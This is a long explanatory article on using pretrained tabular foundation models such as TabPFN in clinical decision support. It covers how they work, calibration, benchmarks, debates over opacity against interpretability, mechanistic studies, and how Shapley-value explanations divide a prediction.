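# Opaque pretrained tabular models in medical decision support: safety, explanation, audit and regulation

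## How a pretrained tabular model becomes the core of a clinical tool

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's information to give a clinician something to act on, such as an alert, a suggested dose or a risk estimate. A diagnostic tool estimates whether the patient has a condition now, while a prognostic tool estimates what will happen later, such as death within thirty days or a transfer to intensive care. Many of these tools use tabular data, the part of the medical record that fits in a spreadsheet. Each row represents a patient or hospital stay, and each column holds a variable such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory value or a diagnosis code. Another column, the label, holds the outcome that the tool should predict.

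For decades, the calculation inside a clinical tool was a formula or program fitted to past patients for that one purpose. A growing number of medical studies now use a tabular foundation model instead, a model pretrained on very many tables that can predict on a new table without further training. The most used in medicine is TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), from the German company Prior Labs. The company trains it on artificial tables, and it takes in a hospital's patient records only when it makes a prediction. It has no coefficients linking, say, blood pressure to the predicted risk that a clinician or auditor could inspect, and most of the difficulties in explaining, checking and regulating these tools stem from this.

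### Training on artificial tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues proposed the underlying method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), which is to train a network to predict from tables, using a new invented table each time. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues describe how they used it to train TabPFN v2, the version that brought the method into wide use, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025).

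A program first randomly chooses the size of an artificial table, the number of its columns and the difficulty of the task. It then generates a random causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Random noise enters at the top of the graph and passes along the arrows through randomly chosen functions, which may be small neural networks, decision trees or steps that turn a number into a category. More noise is added along the way. The program picks some points in the graph as the columns of the table and one as the label. Finally, it distorts some columns, rounds others into bins and deletes some values. The data in the finished table do not represent anything real, though a column may by chance behave like blood pressure readings.

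Statisticians call such a recipe a prior because it encodes expectations about tables before the model sees a real one. Its details matter for medicine. For example, the v2 recipe deletes values purely at random, whereas a missing lactate result in a hospital often means that no doctor thought the patient ill enough to order the test.

During training, the program hides the labels of some rows in a table, and a transformer uses everything left visible to estimate the probability of each possible value for each hidden label. A transformer is a neural network in which each element of the input draws on the others, with weights computed afresh for each input. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label, so it is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. After each batch of tables, an optimiser slightly adjusts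 the network's own weights to lower the penalty. Hollmann and colleagues repeated this over about 130 million artificial tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, and then froze the network's weights.

### From a context table to a probability

To use the frozen network, a developer gives it a table of real patients with known outcomes, called the context table, plus a row for a new patient whose outcome is blank. *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models* describes combining the labelled and unlabelled rows into a single table, from which one forward pass (one run of the numbers through the network) produces a probability for every blank label. The network does this by in-context learning, without changing its weights. The same ability lets a chatbot pick up a format from two or three samples in a prompt.

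The quantity that the network aims at comes from Bayesian statistics:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

Here x is the new patient's row, y is the outcome and D is the context table. A task t is one complete hypothesis about how rows give rise to outcomes; each random graph in the prior, with its functions, is one such hypothesis. The term p(t | D) is the probability of the hypothesis given the context table, and p(y | x, t) is the probability of the outcome for this patient if the hypothesis is right. The integral averages p(y | x, t) over all hypotheses, weighting each by p(t | D). The result on the left is the posterior predictive distribution.

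Suppose the prior contained only two hypotheses. Under one, a high respiratory rate is dangerous and the new patient's risk is 40%. Under the other, it is harmless and her risk is 10%. If the context table makes the first hypothesis three times as probable as the second, her predicted risk is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 32.5%.

TabPFN's network estimates the answer directly from the table, without computing this sum. Müller and colleagues proved that the training penalty equals, up to a constant, the average gap between the network's estimate and the exact answer on tables drawn from the prior. For Gaussian processes, a classical family of smooth curves, they could compute the exact answer, and the network's estimate was almost indistinguishable from it. For a prior as rich as v2's, no exact answer is available for comparison. The proof also concerns averages over artificial tables, so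 it gives no guarantee for one hospital's table, which may resemble nothing that the prior generates.

Inside v2, every cell of the table is represented by its own list of numbers. The model updates each cell using first the other cells in its row and then the same column in other patients, and it alternates these two operations through twelve layers. For a new patient, the only other patients it uses are those in the context table, so the result does not depend on who else is in the queue. The order of the columns can still affect the output slightly. Although v2 is usually described as making a single pass, by default it therefore averages four passes for a classification, with the columns shuffled and the data prepared differently each time.

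### What older methods leave behind

Logistic regression, the usual method for medical risk scores, fits one coefficient to each variable. The model multiplies each of the patient's values by its coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The fitted model is short enough to print on a card, and a doctor can see how much ten more years of age add to the total.

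Gradient boosting, commonly done with XGBoost, CatBoost or LightGBM, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Nobody reads the whole model, but once trained it is fixed, serves one task, and can run without the patient records used to train it.

TabPFN does not produce a separate trained model for each clinical task. Its software has the customary "fit" command, but Mindful Modeler's *The rise of tabular foundation models* points out that no training happens there and that the so-called training data must be present at every prediction. The weights are the same for a sepsis tool and a credit score, and everything specific to the disease is in that data, known as the context table. Adding fifty patients to the table may therefore change every later prediction, even though the weights stay the same. The table also contains patient records, which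 are distributed with any tool that includes it.

Two engineering techniques blur this contrast. The first is to process the context table once and store the intermediate results, which cut the computation from 32 seconds to 0.1 in one test of v2. The stored results still derive from the individual records. The second is distillation, for which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced an engine that produces an ordinary neural network or tree ensemble imitating TabPFN-2.5 on one dataset. The resulting model is a fitted object that takes a single patient's row and needs no context table. Prior Labs recommends it partly for settings where regulation makes a new class of model hard to adopt.

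### One patient, from record to screen

As an example, we use an invented tool that estimates the chance that an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman admitted with pneumonia, will need intensive care within 48 hours. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* (Yu, Saffaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a real tool built in a similar way, which uses TabPFN to predict whether breathing support through a mask will be enough for patients with respiratory failure. We compare some of its design choices with those of the invented tool.

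The process begins with the patient's record. Nurses enter a respiratory rate of 28 and an oxygen saturation of 91%, the laboratory reports her urea, and nobody has ordered a lactate test. The hospital controls this step, including the units in which it stores each result. In NIVPredict, clinicians type the values into a web form themselves.

The next step is preprocessing, where control passes to the manufacturer, which is legally responsible for the clinical tool. The manufacturer has chosen which twelve of the hundreds of items in the patient's record become columns, and has defined "respiratory rate" as the highest value in the first four hours. For NIVPredict, a search algorithm selected 13 variables, several of which are changes over the first two hours of treatment. The model supplier's code then prepares the data a second time. In v2, it rescales every column using the mean and standard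 deviation of the context table. If the earlier patients in that table averaged 22 breaths a minute with a standard deviation of 6, her rate of 28 enters the network as +1. If they were sicker and averaged 28, the same rate would enter as 0.

The context table contains data on 800 earlier pneumonia patients from three hospitals, 120 of whom needed intensive care. By assembling it, the manufacturer decided which patients the prediction draws on and what counted as "needing" intensive care. These decisions shape the predictions, as fitting coefficients did in an older score. The data can come from far away from the patient. NIVPredict's table covers 665 people from a Brazilian trial, while the clinicians who tried the tool worked in the English Midlands.

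The patient's row is added to the 800 labelled rows with its own label blank, and the network returns 0.27. The model supplier controls the weights that produced this number. It may also control the computer that runs the network, if the manufacturer has chosen a cloud service over a machine inside the hospital.

The model's raw probabilities often need correction, and the manufacturer can correct them with a curve fitted to data from additional patients. NIVPredict uses one such method, Beta calibration. In the invented tool, the correction lowers a probability of 0.27 to 0.22.

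The tool then applies a threshold to turn the predicted probability into advice. It flags anyone at 20% or above, so it flags her. Of five patients at exactly 20%, one will need intensive care and four will not, so whoever set the threshold has judged that one necessary review justifies four unnecessary ones. That judgement is about staffing and harm, and TabPFN does not inform it. A manufacturer may set the threshold or leave it to the hospital. Yu and colleagues propose no threshold and let each clinician decide how much confidence to require.

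The last part is the screen, where the clinician reads "22%, high risk, consider intensive care review." The manufacturer designs the screen and also chooses its wording. NIVPredict displays the predicted outcome and its probability. A screen like that could show her result as "intensive care not needed, confidence 78%", which expresses the same probability but gives a rather different message. The clinician then decides what happens to her.

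### Ranking and calibration

Whether 0.22 is a good prediction cannot be read off one patient. Studies judge a model over many patients, mostly by two measures.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who needed intensive care had predicted risks of 70% and 30%, and three who did not had 40%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who needed intensive care with each who did not gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong, because it gave the patient at 30% a lower risk than the patient at 40%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

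Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients assigned a 20% risk have the outcome. Checking calibration takes far more than five patients. If 100 patients were assigned a 20% risk of going to intensive care and 40 of them went, the tool is badly calibrated at that risk level.

A high AUROC does not justify a threshold in per cent, because a model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. If all five risks in the example were halved, to 35%, 15%, 20%, 10% and 5%, every pair would keep its order and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the average predicted risk would drop from 34% to 17%, in a group where 40% had the outcome. With the threshold at 20%, the tool would miss one of the two patients who needed intensive care, whereas before it caught both.

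### Why medicine took it up

Clinical tables are often small because each row may require consent, laboratory work and months of follow-up. TabPFN's developers designed it for small tables. In benchmarks by Hollmann and colleagues, which covered many fields besides medicine, TabPFN v2 did as well with half the rows as the next best method did with all of them. Boosted trees usually need tuning, a search for the settings that work best, but TabPFN does not. V2 took 2.8 seconds on an average classification table and beat methods allowed four hours for tuning. It also accepts missing values and categories without special treatment. This saves a lot of work for a hospital research group with a few hundred patients and no machine-learning engineer.

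Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, add a reason that applies to whole institutions: the model does not need retraining when the outcome definition changes or a new variable becomes available. Because the pretraining data are artificial, the supplier also avoids the governance problems of training on real records. The same researchers found that the advantage shrinks with rare outcomes and very many variables, both common in health records. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Ioannidis (2026), in *TabBioMed*, found that foundation models were the strongest family across 94 biomedical datasets. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found that TabPFN-2.5 was roughly level with the best older method on each of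 twelve clinical tasks.

### Versions and their limits

The first TabPFN (2022) handled 1,000 rows of clean numerical data and was mainly a proof of concept. The limits have since risen quickly, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the latest figures.

| Version | Released | Size limits, rows × columns | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 × 500 | Categories, missing values, numerical outcomes |
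| 2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 × 2,000 at release; later listed as 100,000 × 2,000 | Deeper network, distillation |
| 3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 × 200, or 100,000 × 2,000, or 1,000 × 20,000 | New architecture, wider prior, faster repeat predictions |

An intermediate version, 2.6, has the same listed limits as 2.5. These limits are the table sizes at which the supplier has shown strong results, and larger tables may still run. The clinical tasks that Shaktah and colleagues assembled ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, so the smallest was within the limits of every version from v2 on and the largest exceeded those of 2.5.

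Version 3 instead compresses each patient into a single string of numbers before comparing patients with one another. For classification, it computes the probability of an outcome as the weighted share of context patients who had that outcome. If the weights of the 800 pneumonia patients sum to one, and the 120 who needed intensive care carry 0.27 of the total, the output is 0.27, before any averaging over several passes. Its prior also includes tables that change over time and tables in which the new rows differ from the old, both of which are familiar conditions in hospitals.

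The name "TabPFN" alone therefore does not identify the model used in a study or product, and even adding the version number may not be enough. Prior Labs also released Real-TabPFN-2.5, which was trained further on 43 real tables, so the claim that TabPFN learned only from artificial data is false for that variant. A stronger variant of version 3 is available only through the supplier's online service or an enterprise contract. The licence for the downloadable version 3 allows research and internal evaluation but bars production use, so a manufacturer needs a commercial agreement before it can build a product on the model.

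Manufacturers have other suppliers. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* presents another in-context model trained on artificial tables. Kong announced in *Mitra-v2* (November 2026) that Amazon's entry led all single models on TabArena, the field's standard benchmark. Prior Labs had held that place six months earlier with version 3 of its model.

### Published models and tools in use

Prior Labs counted 100 published applications of its software in November 2025, more than 50 of them in healthcare. By May 2026 it reported more than 200, with 98 in healthcare and the life sciences, and 3.2 million downloads. The growth is clear, but the supplier compiled the lists itself. A download means only that a computer fetched the package, often automatically, so the download count does not measure how many hospitals use the model or for how many patients.

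A published application of a pretrained tabular model is usually not a clinical tool. In the typical study, researchers take a table of past patients, hide some of the outcomes, have the model predict them and report an AUROC. No clinician sees a prediction in time to use it in a decision. The study covers only the prediction step, whereas a clinical tool also needs a live patient record as input, a threshold for acting on the prediction, a screen to display the result and a manufacturer responsible for the whole system.

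Prior Labs, the supplier, publicises two health projects that are further along, but neither is routine care. One is a collaboration with Oxford Cancer Analytics on blood tests for lung disease, which is development work (Prior Labs, 2025). The other is the NHS pilot of the ventilation tool. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN helps clinicians predict intubation*, only researchers reviewed the pilot's predictions, not the treating doctors.

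## What is opaque in these models, and whether accuracy can justify it

A model is opaque to a person who lacks a usable explanation for its output. An engineer who has every weight of TabPFN may still be unable to tell a doctor why the model estimated 22% for the woman with pneumonia.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, follows the philosopher Kathleen Creel in distinguishing not knowing how a model behaves in general from not knowing how it produced a particular output. Grote also observes that medicine already tolerates much opacity, since few clinicians could explain how a CT scanner works. On this view, opacity is harmful only when it obstructs some purpose. The two most important purposes in the clinic are making sure that a model will work on patients beyond those used to develop it and letting clinicians judge when to overrule it.

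### Four sources of opacity

Four separate things make a tabular foundation model opaque. Boosted trees share some of them, and publishing the weights removes only one.

| Source | Do boosted trees share it? | Do open weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Yes | Yes, for the network itself |
| Size of the network | In milder form | No |
| A synthetic prior that states no medical assumption | In part | No |
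| Dependence on the whole context table | No | No |

A company can keep boosted trees as secret as TabPFN by running a fitted XGBoost model on its own server and showing customers only the results. Even when a model's weights are open, a manufacturer may withhold its context table and preprocessing code. Most outsiders cannot inspect a tool built on the stronger variant of TabPFN-3, because that variant is not free to download. They could collect the tool's predictions, but predictions alone do not determine how much each variable contributed. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) starts from the fact that two models can produce identical predictions even though the variables contribute differently in each.

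*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) counts about 7 million weights in the 12 transformer blocks of TabPFN v2, 51 million in the 24 blocks of version 3 and 1.6 billion in Google's TabFM. A block is one repeated unit of the network, roughly what other researchers call a layer. With boosted trees, a person with enough time can at least follow one record down each of several hundred trees, though nobody can hold the sum of them in mind.

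The recipe behind TabPFN v2's prior contains no medical assumptions, since none of its random graphs and functions refers to a body, a drug or a hospital. A kidney specialist who wrote down a risk model would state such assumptions, for instance that risk does not fall as creatinine rises. Even someone who studied the recipe closely could not derive from it what the network will assume about creatinine. Boosted trees also start without medical knowledge, but they have no pretraining, and the main software libraries let a developer impose constraints directly, such as a risk that never falls as a given variable rises. Shaktah and colleagues count TabPFN's limited room for such constraints among its disadvantages.

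These models differ most from older ones in that they depend on a context table. An auditor can examine trained boosted trees on their own. TabPFN's weights contain nothing specific to the disease, so the auditor also needs the context table, which consists of confidential records.

Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, offer a partial remedy. They fit simple linear models to the network's internal representations and use them to estimate how much each context record influences the predictions, in a single forward pass. In one test, they looked for mislabelled records, which are likely in a table that a manufacturer has assembled from several hospitals. The influence scores are still estimates from a second model, so the usual doubt remains about whether it matches the first.

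### What researchers have found inside the network

Open weights do allow experiments. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for something like a regression coefficient inside TabPFN v2. They built tables from known formulas, such as z = αx + βy, and recorded the numbers passing through each layer. They then trained a simple model, called a probe, to recover a chosen quantity from those numbers.

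The probe failed when Gupta and colleagues gave v2 a separate context table for each pair of coefficients and pooled the recordings. It recovered the coefficients well when they merged all the pairs into one large table, with an extra column to mark which pair applied, though they suspect it did so partly by recognising the pair. The network seems to encode coefficients differently for each context table, so an auditor who had located the "coefficient" of blood pressure in one hospital's tool could not expect to find it in the same place in another's.

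They also tested z = a × b + c and could recover the product a × b from the middle layers, which they take as evidence that the network computes the formula in steps. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the final answer became readable at about the same depth as the product, and a probe shows only that a quantity is present, not that the network uses it. The formulas were also far simpler than the relationships in patient records.

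Interventions give stronger evidence. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions on 49 general datasets. A transformer's attention weights set how strongly one row draws on each of the others. At layer 9 of TabPFN v2, these weights suddenly concentrate on a handful of context rows. Biloš and colleagues used the weights to take a weighted vote among the rows' known outcomes. If three earlier patients carry weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the patients with 0.5 and 0.2 needed intensive care, the vote gives a risk of 0.7. Across the datasets, the vote correlated with the model's own probabilities at 0.89 on average, and at 0.93 where there were only two possible outcomes. Forcing the layer-9 weights to be equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

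So v2 behaves rather like a doctor who recalls a few similar cases. But the vote on its own was five percentage points less accurate than the full model, and Biloš and colleagues offer it as a description of behaviour, without claiming that it is the internal computation. An auditor could list the earlier patients with the most weight, but the reasons they count as similar lie in the preceding layers, and ordinary nearest-neighbour comparisons did not reproduce them. The vote also has a practical weakness, since deliberately flipping the labels of the most heavily weighted rows damaged the predictions.

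The finding does not carry over to other models. TabICLv2, which has similar accuracy, behaves as if it averaged the context rows for each outcome and picked the outcome whose average was closest to the new row. Applying either model's rule to the other lowered performance by 33 to 40 percentage points. Two tools with the same AUROC may therefore make errors on different patients. TabPFN-3 seems to differ from both models. Cannistraci and Vogt found that its blocks spread attention almost evenly over the context in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and in a physics dataset.

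In their main experiment, from October 2026, they tested how much of the network the predictions need. They took eight models and 171 datasets, eight of them clinical, and replaced consecutive blocks with one linear map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. They fitted the map, without labels, to imitate the output of the blocks it replaced. Replacing half the blocks reduced AUROC by at most 0.002 on the median dataset. With only one of its 24 blocks kept, TabPFN-3 lost 0.009 on MIMIC-III. TabPFN v2 did much worse with a single block, losing 0.10 on average. Most models fell to chance level when the researchers removed the blocks without replacing them, so the blocks' computation matters, but a linear map can imitate most of it.

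Size is therefore a weaker source of opacity than the parameter counts suggest. Even a one-block TabPFN-3 is not readable, though, because it still has several million weights and depends on its context table. The summary measure is also AUROC, which can stay the same while individual predicted risks change. The six models with a layout like TabPFN-3's had their largest loss, 0.128 on average, on an artificial puzzle whose label follows a logical rule over several columns. Diagnostic criteria often have that form ("at least two of these four signs"), so a manufacturer who shortened a network would have to check such cases separately.

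### The argument for interpretable models

None of this gives a clinician a model to check at the bedside. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. Drawing on Grote's account, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to grasp how the inputs lead to the output, or they will miss the model's errors.
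2. With an opaque model, they have only post-hoc explanations to go on.
3. Post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the model and can mislead.
4. An interpretable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one, given careful modelling and good data.
5. So they should use the interpretable model.

Rudin gives no all-purpose definition of "interpretable", but interpretable models are all constrained in some way. The developer might limit the model to a few variables, or to effects that add up, so that a person with the right background can see, with reasonable effort, how the inputs produce the output. Logistic regression is the standard example.

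There is good evidence that hidden reasoning can hide errors. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of the networks relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who could see this would not use those networks. Tabular data can mislead a model in the same way. For example, a missing lactate result may predict survival because it reflects the doctor's judgement that day. But making a model interpretable does not guarantee that anyone will notice its errors. Grote also cites experiments in which people overlooked glitches in quite simple interpretable models because they had too much information in front of them.

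The argument also rules out ensembles of several hundred boosted trees, which meet Rudin's standard no better than a transformer does. A hospital that rejected TabPFN on these grounds and bought a LightGBM tool instead would avoid the context table but still have a model that nobody can read.

### The reply from medical practice

The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Grote's reconstruction of the reply can also be set out in steps:

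1. Medicine has many effective treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands.
2. Because causal knowledge is incomplete, explanations by mechanism often mislead, and all the more so for a model that learns associations.
3. Medicine therefore trusts studies of whether patients do better, above all randomised trials, and ranks mechanism and expert opinion below them.
4. Demanding more of a prediction model than of a drug is a double standard.
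5. So opacity is acceptable in a model that proper trials have shown to help.

London requires evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as years of healthy life, so a manufacturer cannot meet his standard with an AUROC. The typical TabPFN study, run on past patients, would not meet it either.

The analogy with drugs is the weak point. Grote argues that if a drug trial includes the relevant kinds of patient, doctors can often expect the drug to have a similar effect elsewhere, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One eye-disease model outperformed specialists during development, but when it was used in Thailand, poor lighting left many of the images ungradable.

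The analogy with drugs is even weaker for TabPFN. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but a manufacturer who swaps TabPFN's context table changes the predictor, even if the weights and product name stay the same. A trial would provide evidence for only one combination of weights, context table and preprocessing. London's reply can still hold if the manufacturer freezes all three, but it does not support the claim that "TabPFN" has been proven in medicine, however many studies accumulate.

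Some other objections are less damaging. Grote points out that good average performance does not establish that a model is right about an individual. He concedes that the same is true of drugs, so this is no special reason to distrust models. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh give another answer to the charge of a double standard. They argue that when a technical system malfunctions, the cause is a design choice that some person made, and others must be able to examine that choice. This argument has some force against a manufacturer who hides the context table, but less against one who opens everything to inspection and still cannot say what the network does.

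Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a broader version of the reliability view. They would trust an opaque model on the basis of validation, robustness tests, a record of past use, and expert knowledge. Grote likes the list but finds it too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a bad one would count as reliable.

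### Grote's comparison, and some models in between

Grote judges post-hoc explanation, reliability testing and interpretable design by how well they serve the two clinical purposes. Post-hoc explanation can expose a glaring fault, such as reliance on X-ray markers, but it reveals little about the model as a whole. Reliability testing, in London's version, supplies the right sort of evidence but leaves the clinician with little to do except defer. Grote prefers interpretable design, which shows promise for both purposes.

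The preference for interpretable models depends on whether they are accurate enough, which is an empirical question whose answer a new architecture could change. If opaque models became meaningfully more accurate, choosing between the two would be a value judgment. One model would perform brilliantly in some conditions but could go badly wrong in others, while the other would behave stably and be reasonably well understood. Grote would choose the stable model because of the harm a wrong diagnosis can cause.

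Grote doubts that plain regression or a single decision tree could replace the best deep networks, and so recommends hybrids, which keep the network but make part of it inspectable. This doubt comes mainly from medical images, where deep networks have a very large advantage. They do not have the same advantage on tables, as the benchmarks below show, although hybrids for tables also exist.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last stage of TabICL with an explicit weighted average:

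risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if that context patient had the outcome and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. A clinician can list the patients behind a prediction. The researchers also report an effective number of patients, which is ten if ten patients share the weight equally, and a developer can tune the model to keep this number low. The model's accuracy matched that of existing tabular foundation models on 55 general datasets. The measure of similarity remains hidden, because the weights come from distances in a space that the network constructs. TabPFN-3 already ends in a weighted share of context patients, so a clinician can also list the patients behind its predictions, but its measure of similarity is hidden too.

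Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, instead built a model that outputs a baseline and one contribution for each column, which add up exactly to the score. Its average AUROC was 0.848, the same as for a network of the same small design without this additive constraint, while TabPFN v2 scored 0.872. But they trained on artificial tables with only two to five input columns, so the constraint's effect on the accuracy of a full-sized model is unknown. A doctor would learn how much respiratory rate raised the score, but the transformer that computed that amount would be as opaque as before.

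### Testing the accuracy premise

Rudin's argument for readable models depends on their being about as accurate as opaque ones. A manufacturer who defends TabPFN for its accuracy needs it to be clearly more accurate than the alternatives that a clinician or auditor could examine more easily.

Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional models on twelve clinical yes-or-no tasks. TabPFN-2.5 beat the best conventional model on two tasks and lost on ten, and most of the gaps were under 0.02 AUROC. A gap of 0.02 means that the better model correctly ranks only two more of every 100 pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not.

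Several features of the study worked against TabPFN. The researchers compared it on each task with whichever of the twelve models had scored highest, so some of that model's lead will have been luck. They also filled in missing numbers with −9 and split categories into separate columns, although TabPFN can handle both without these changes. The large cohorts may matter most. TabPFN's prior makes up for scarce data, which is less of an advantage when boosted trees can learn from tens of thousands of patients. The researchers capped cohorts at 100,000 for every model to stay within the listed limit of TabPFN version 2.5.

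Shaktah and colleagues report that no confidence intervals overlapped, but they resampled only the training patients, so the intervals omit the variation that comes from which patients were in the test set. Some of the ten losses may therefore be ties. Five of the twelve tasks also come from one São Paulo cancer registry, so their results are not independent. A fair reading is that TabPFN and the conventional models performed about equally well, but TabPFN was slower. Its median running time was 5.5 times that of the best conventional model, even though it ran on a data-centre graphics card and the others ran on ordinary processors.

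All twelve of the winning conventional models were ensembles of trees, which are also hard to interpret, so the result does not support Rudin's case for interpretable models. LightGBM won six tasks, another form of gradient boosting won four, and CatBoost and random forest won one each. Logistic regression was also tested but never came first. On these cohorts, accuracy does not justify accepting a context table. The study leaves open how much accuracy a hospital would lose by insisting on a model it can read.

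TabBioMed, a November 2026 benchmark of 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, gives more favourable results for the newer models. Mateo-Bernadó, Ioannidis and colleagues found at least one foundation model among the top five on 88 of the datasets, compared with 57 for tree-based models and 41 for classical methods such as regression. Among the 21 models that could be run on every dataset, TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0, followed by TabPFN-2.5 at 8.2, CatBoost at 9.1, LightGBM at 10.0 and elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks its coefficients, at 10.9. An average rank of 8.0 is modest for the top model, and it means that the best model changes from one dataset to the next. The top ten models, including CatBoost and LightGBM, did not differ significantly from one another.

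Ranks also don't show how far apart the models were. TabBioMed also reports a score from 0 for the worst model on a dataset to 1 for the best. The median score was 0.93 for TabPFN-2.5, 0.88 for elastic net and 0.87 for LightGBM. By that measure, elastic net, which is in the same family as the old risk scores, did about as well as boosted trees and came fairly close to TabPFN. This gives Rudin some support, although a regression on thousands of genes is too large to print on a card. Many of the datasets concern genes, proteins or drug molecules, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about bedside records than its size suggests. Some of its creators also developed two of the foundation models it tests.

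The case for TabPFN should be strongest in small cohorts, and TabBioMed partly supports this. It groups classification tasks by number of rows and columns, and a foundation model led in every group. Among tables with few rows, TabICLv2 led on narrow tables and Real-TabPFN-2.5 on wide ones. But the lead over classical methods shrank as the number of columns grew relative to the number of patients, and small genetic studies usually have many columns and few patients.

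Sena and Azevedo's benchmark includes three small medical tables, on diabetes, liver disease and breast tumours, each with 569 to 768 rows. TabPFN v2 beat random forest on all three, by 0.010 to 0.025. But their baseline, a miniature network, beat v2 on two of them, so gaps of this size may be little more than noise.

Shaktah and colleagues list 21 earlier clinical comparisons, of which seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured conventional models and seven gave mixed results. Eighteen appeared in 2023 or 2024, before version 2 existed, so they tested the original model with its limit of 1,000 rows. Data preparation and tuning of the rival models also varied between studies, which could easily explain performance gaps of a point or two.

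An accuracy advantage is most plausible in small cohorts, where it is also hardest to demonstrate. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented pneumonia tool holds back 30% of its 800 patients for testing. About 36 of those 240 patients will have needed intensive care. If the AUROC is about 0.80, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09. Testing two models on the same patients reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, but rarely enough to distinguish a gap of 0.02 from chance.

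The accuracy premise therefore holds in a fairly narrow area. It is plausible for small tables, particularly those with a moderate number of columns, but the expected gain there is usually slight. For large cohorts, the clinical evidence on version 2.5 counts against it, though Shaktah and colleagues did not test version 3, which can take a million rows. The best model varies so much between datasets that an average over 94 of them cannot show which is best for a particular tool. The manufacturer can check with little effort by fitting a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to the same patients. If the regression performs within the margin of error of the opaque model, accuracy is no reason to choose the opaque one.

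## What explanations computed after a prediction show

A manufacturer that keeps an opaque model can still display a post-hoc explanation, which is a description of a prediction that a separate method computes afterwards. For the woman with pneumonia, this might be a bar chart in which her respiratory rate adds six percentage points to her predicted risk and her urea adds four. The usual method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the input variables.

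SHAP runs the model many times with altered inputs and records how the output changes, so the chart describes the model's behaviour but not its internal calculation. By contrast, the patient weights listed by Miftachov and colleagues' model are the last step of its calculation. The six points in the chart are also not a causal effect. A sedative would slow her breathing and might lower the model's output, but it would not treat her pneumonia and could kill her. The chart doesn't justify sending her to intensive care either, because it doesn't show that patients like her do better there.

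The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* uses "explainability" to mean whether a method gives explanations that physicians can understand, and "interpretability" to mean how clear the model's inner workings are. A SHAP chart can give physicians an explanation they understand while the model's inner workings remain unclear.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Let v(S) be the risk that the model predicts when it knows only the variables in the set S. With M variables in all, the Shapley value of variable j is

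φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before j. The second is the change in the prediction when j is revealed to the model after the variables in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction from revealing j, taken over all orderings.

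For example, a model with two variables, lactate and age, might predict a baseline risk of 10% with neither known, 25% with lactate alone, 15% with age alone, and 40% with both. Lactate adds 15 points if it comes first (from 10% to 25%) and 25 if it comes second (from 15% to 40%), for an average of 20. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 10. The two averages add up to 30 points, the gap between the baseline and the full prediction. Alone, the variables add only 15 and 5 points. The other 10 appear only when the model has both, and the formula splits them equally.

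Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which Olsen and Christensen (2026) set out in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. The values must add up to the full prediction minus the baseline. Two variables that always add the same amount must get equal values, and a variable that never changes the payoff must get zero. If a payoff is a weighted sum of several others, its values must be the same weighted sum of theirs.

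The proof takes v(S) as given, but for a prediction model someone has to define it. A model built on twelve columns needs twelve values, so whoever computes v(S) for only three of them must choose how to handle the other nine, and different choices give different explanation charts for the same patient.

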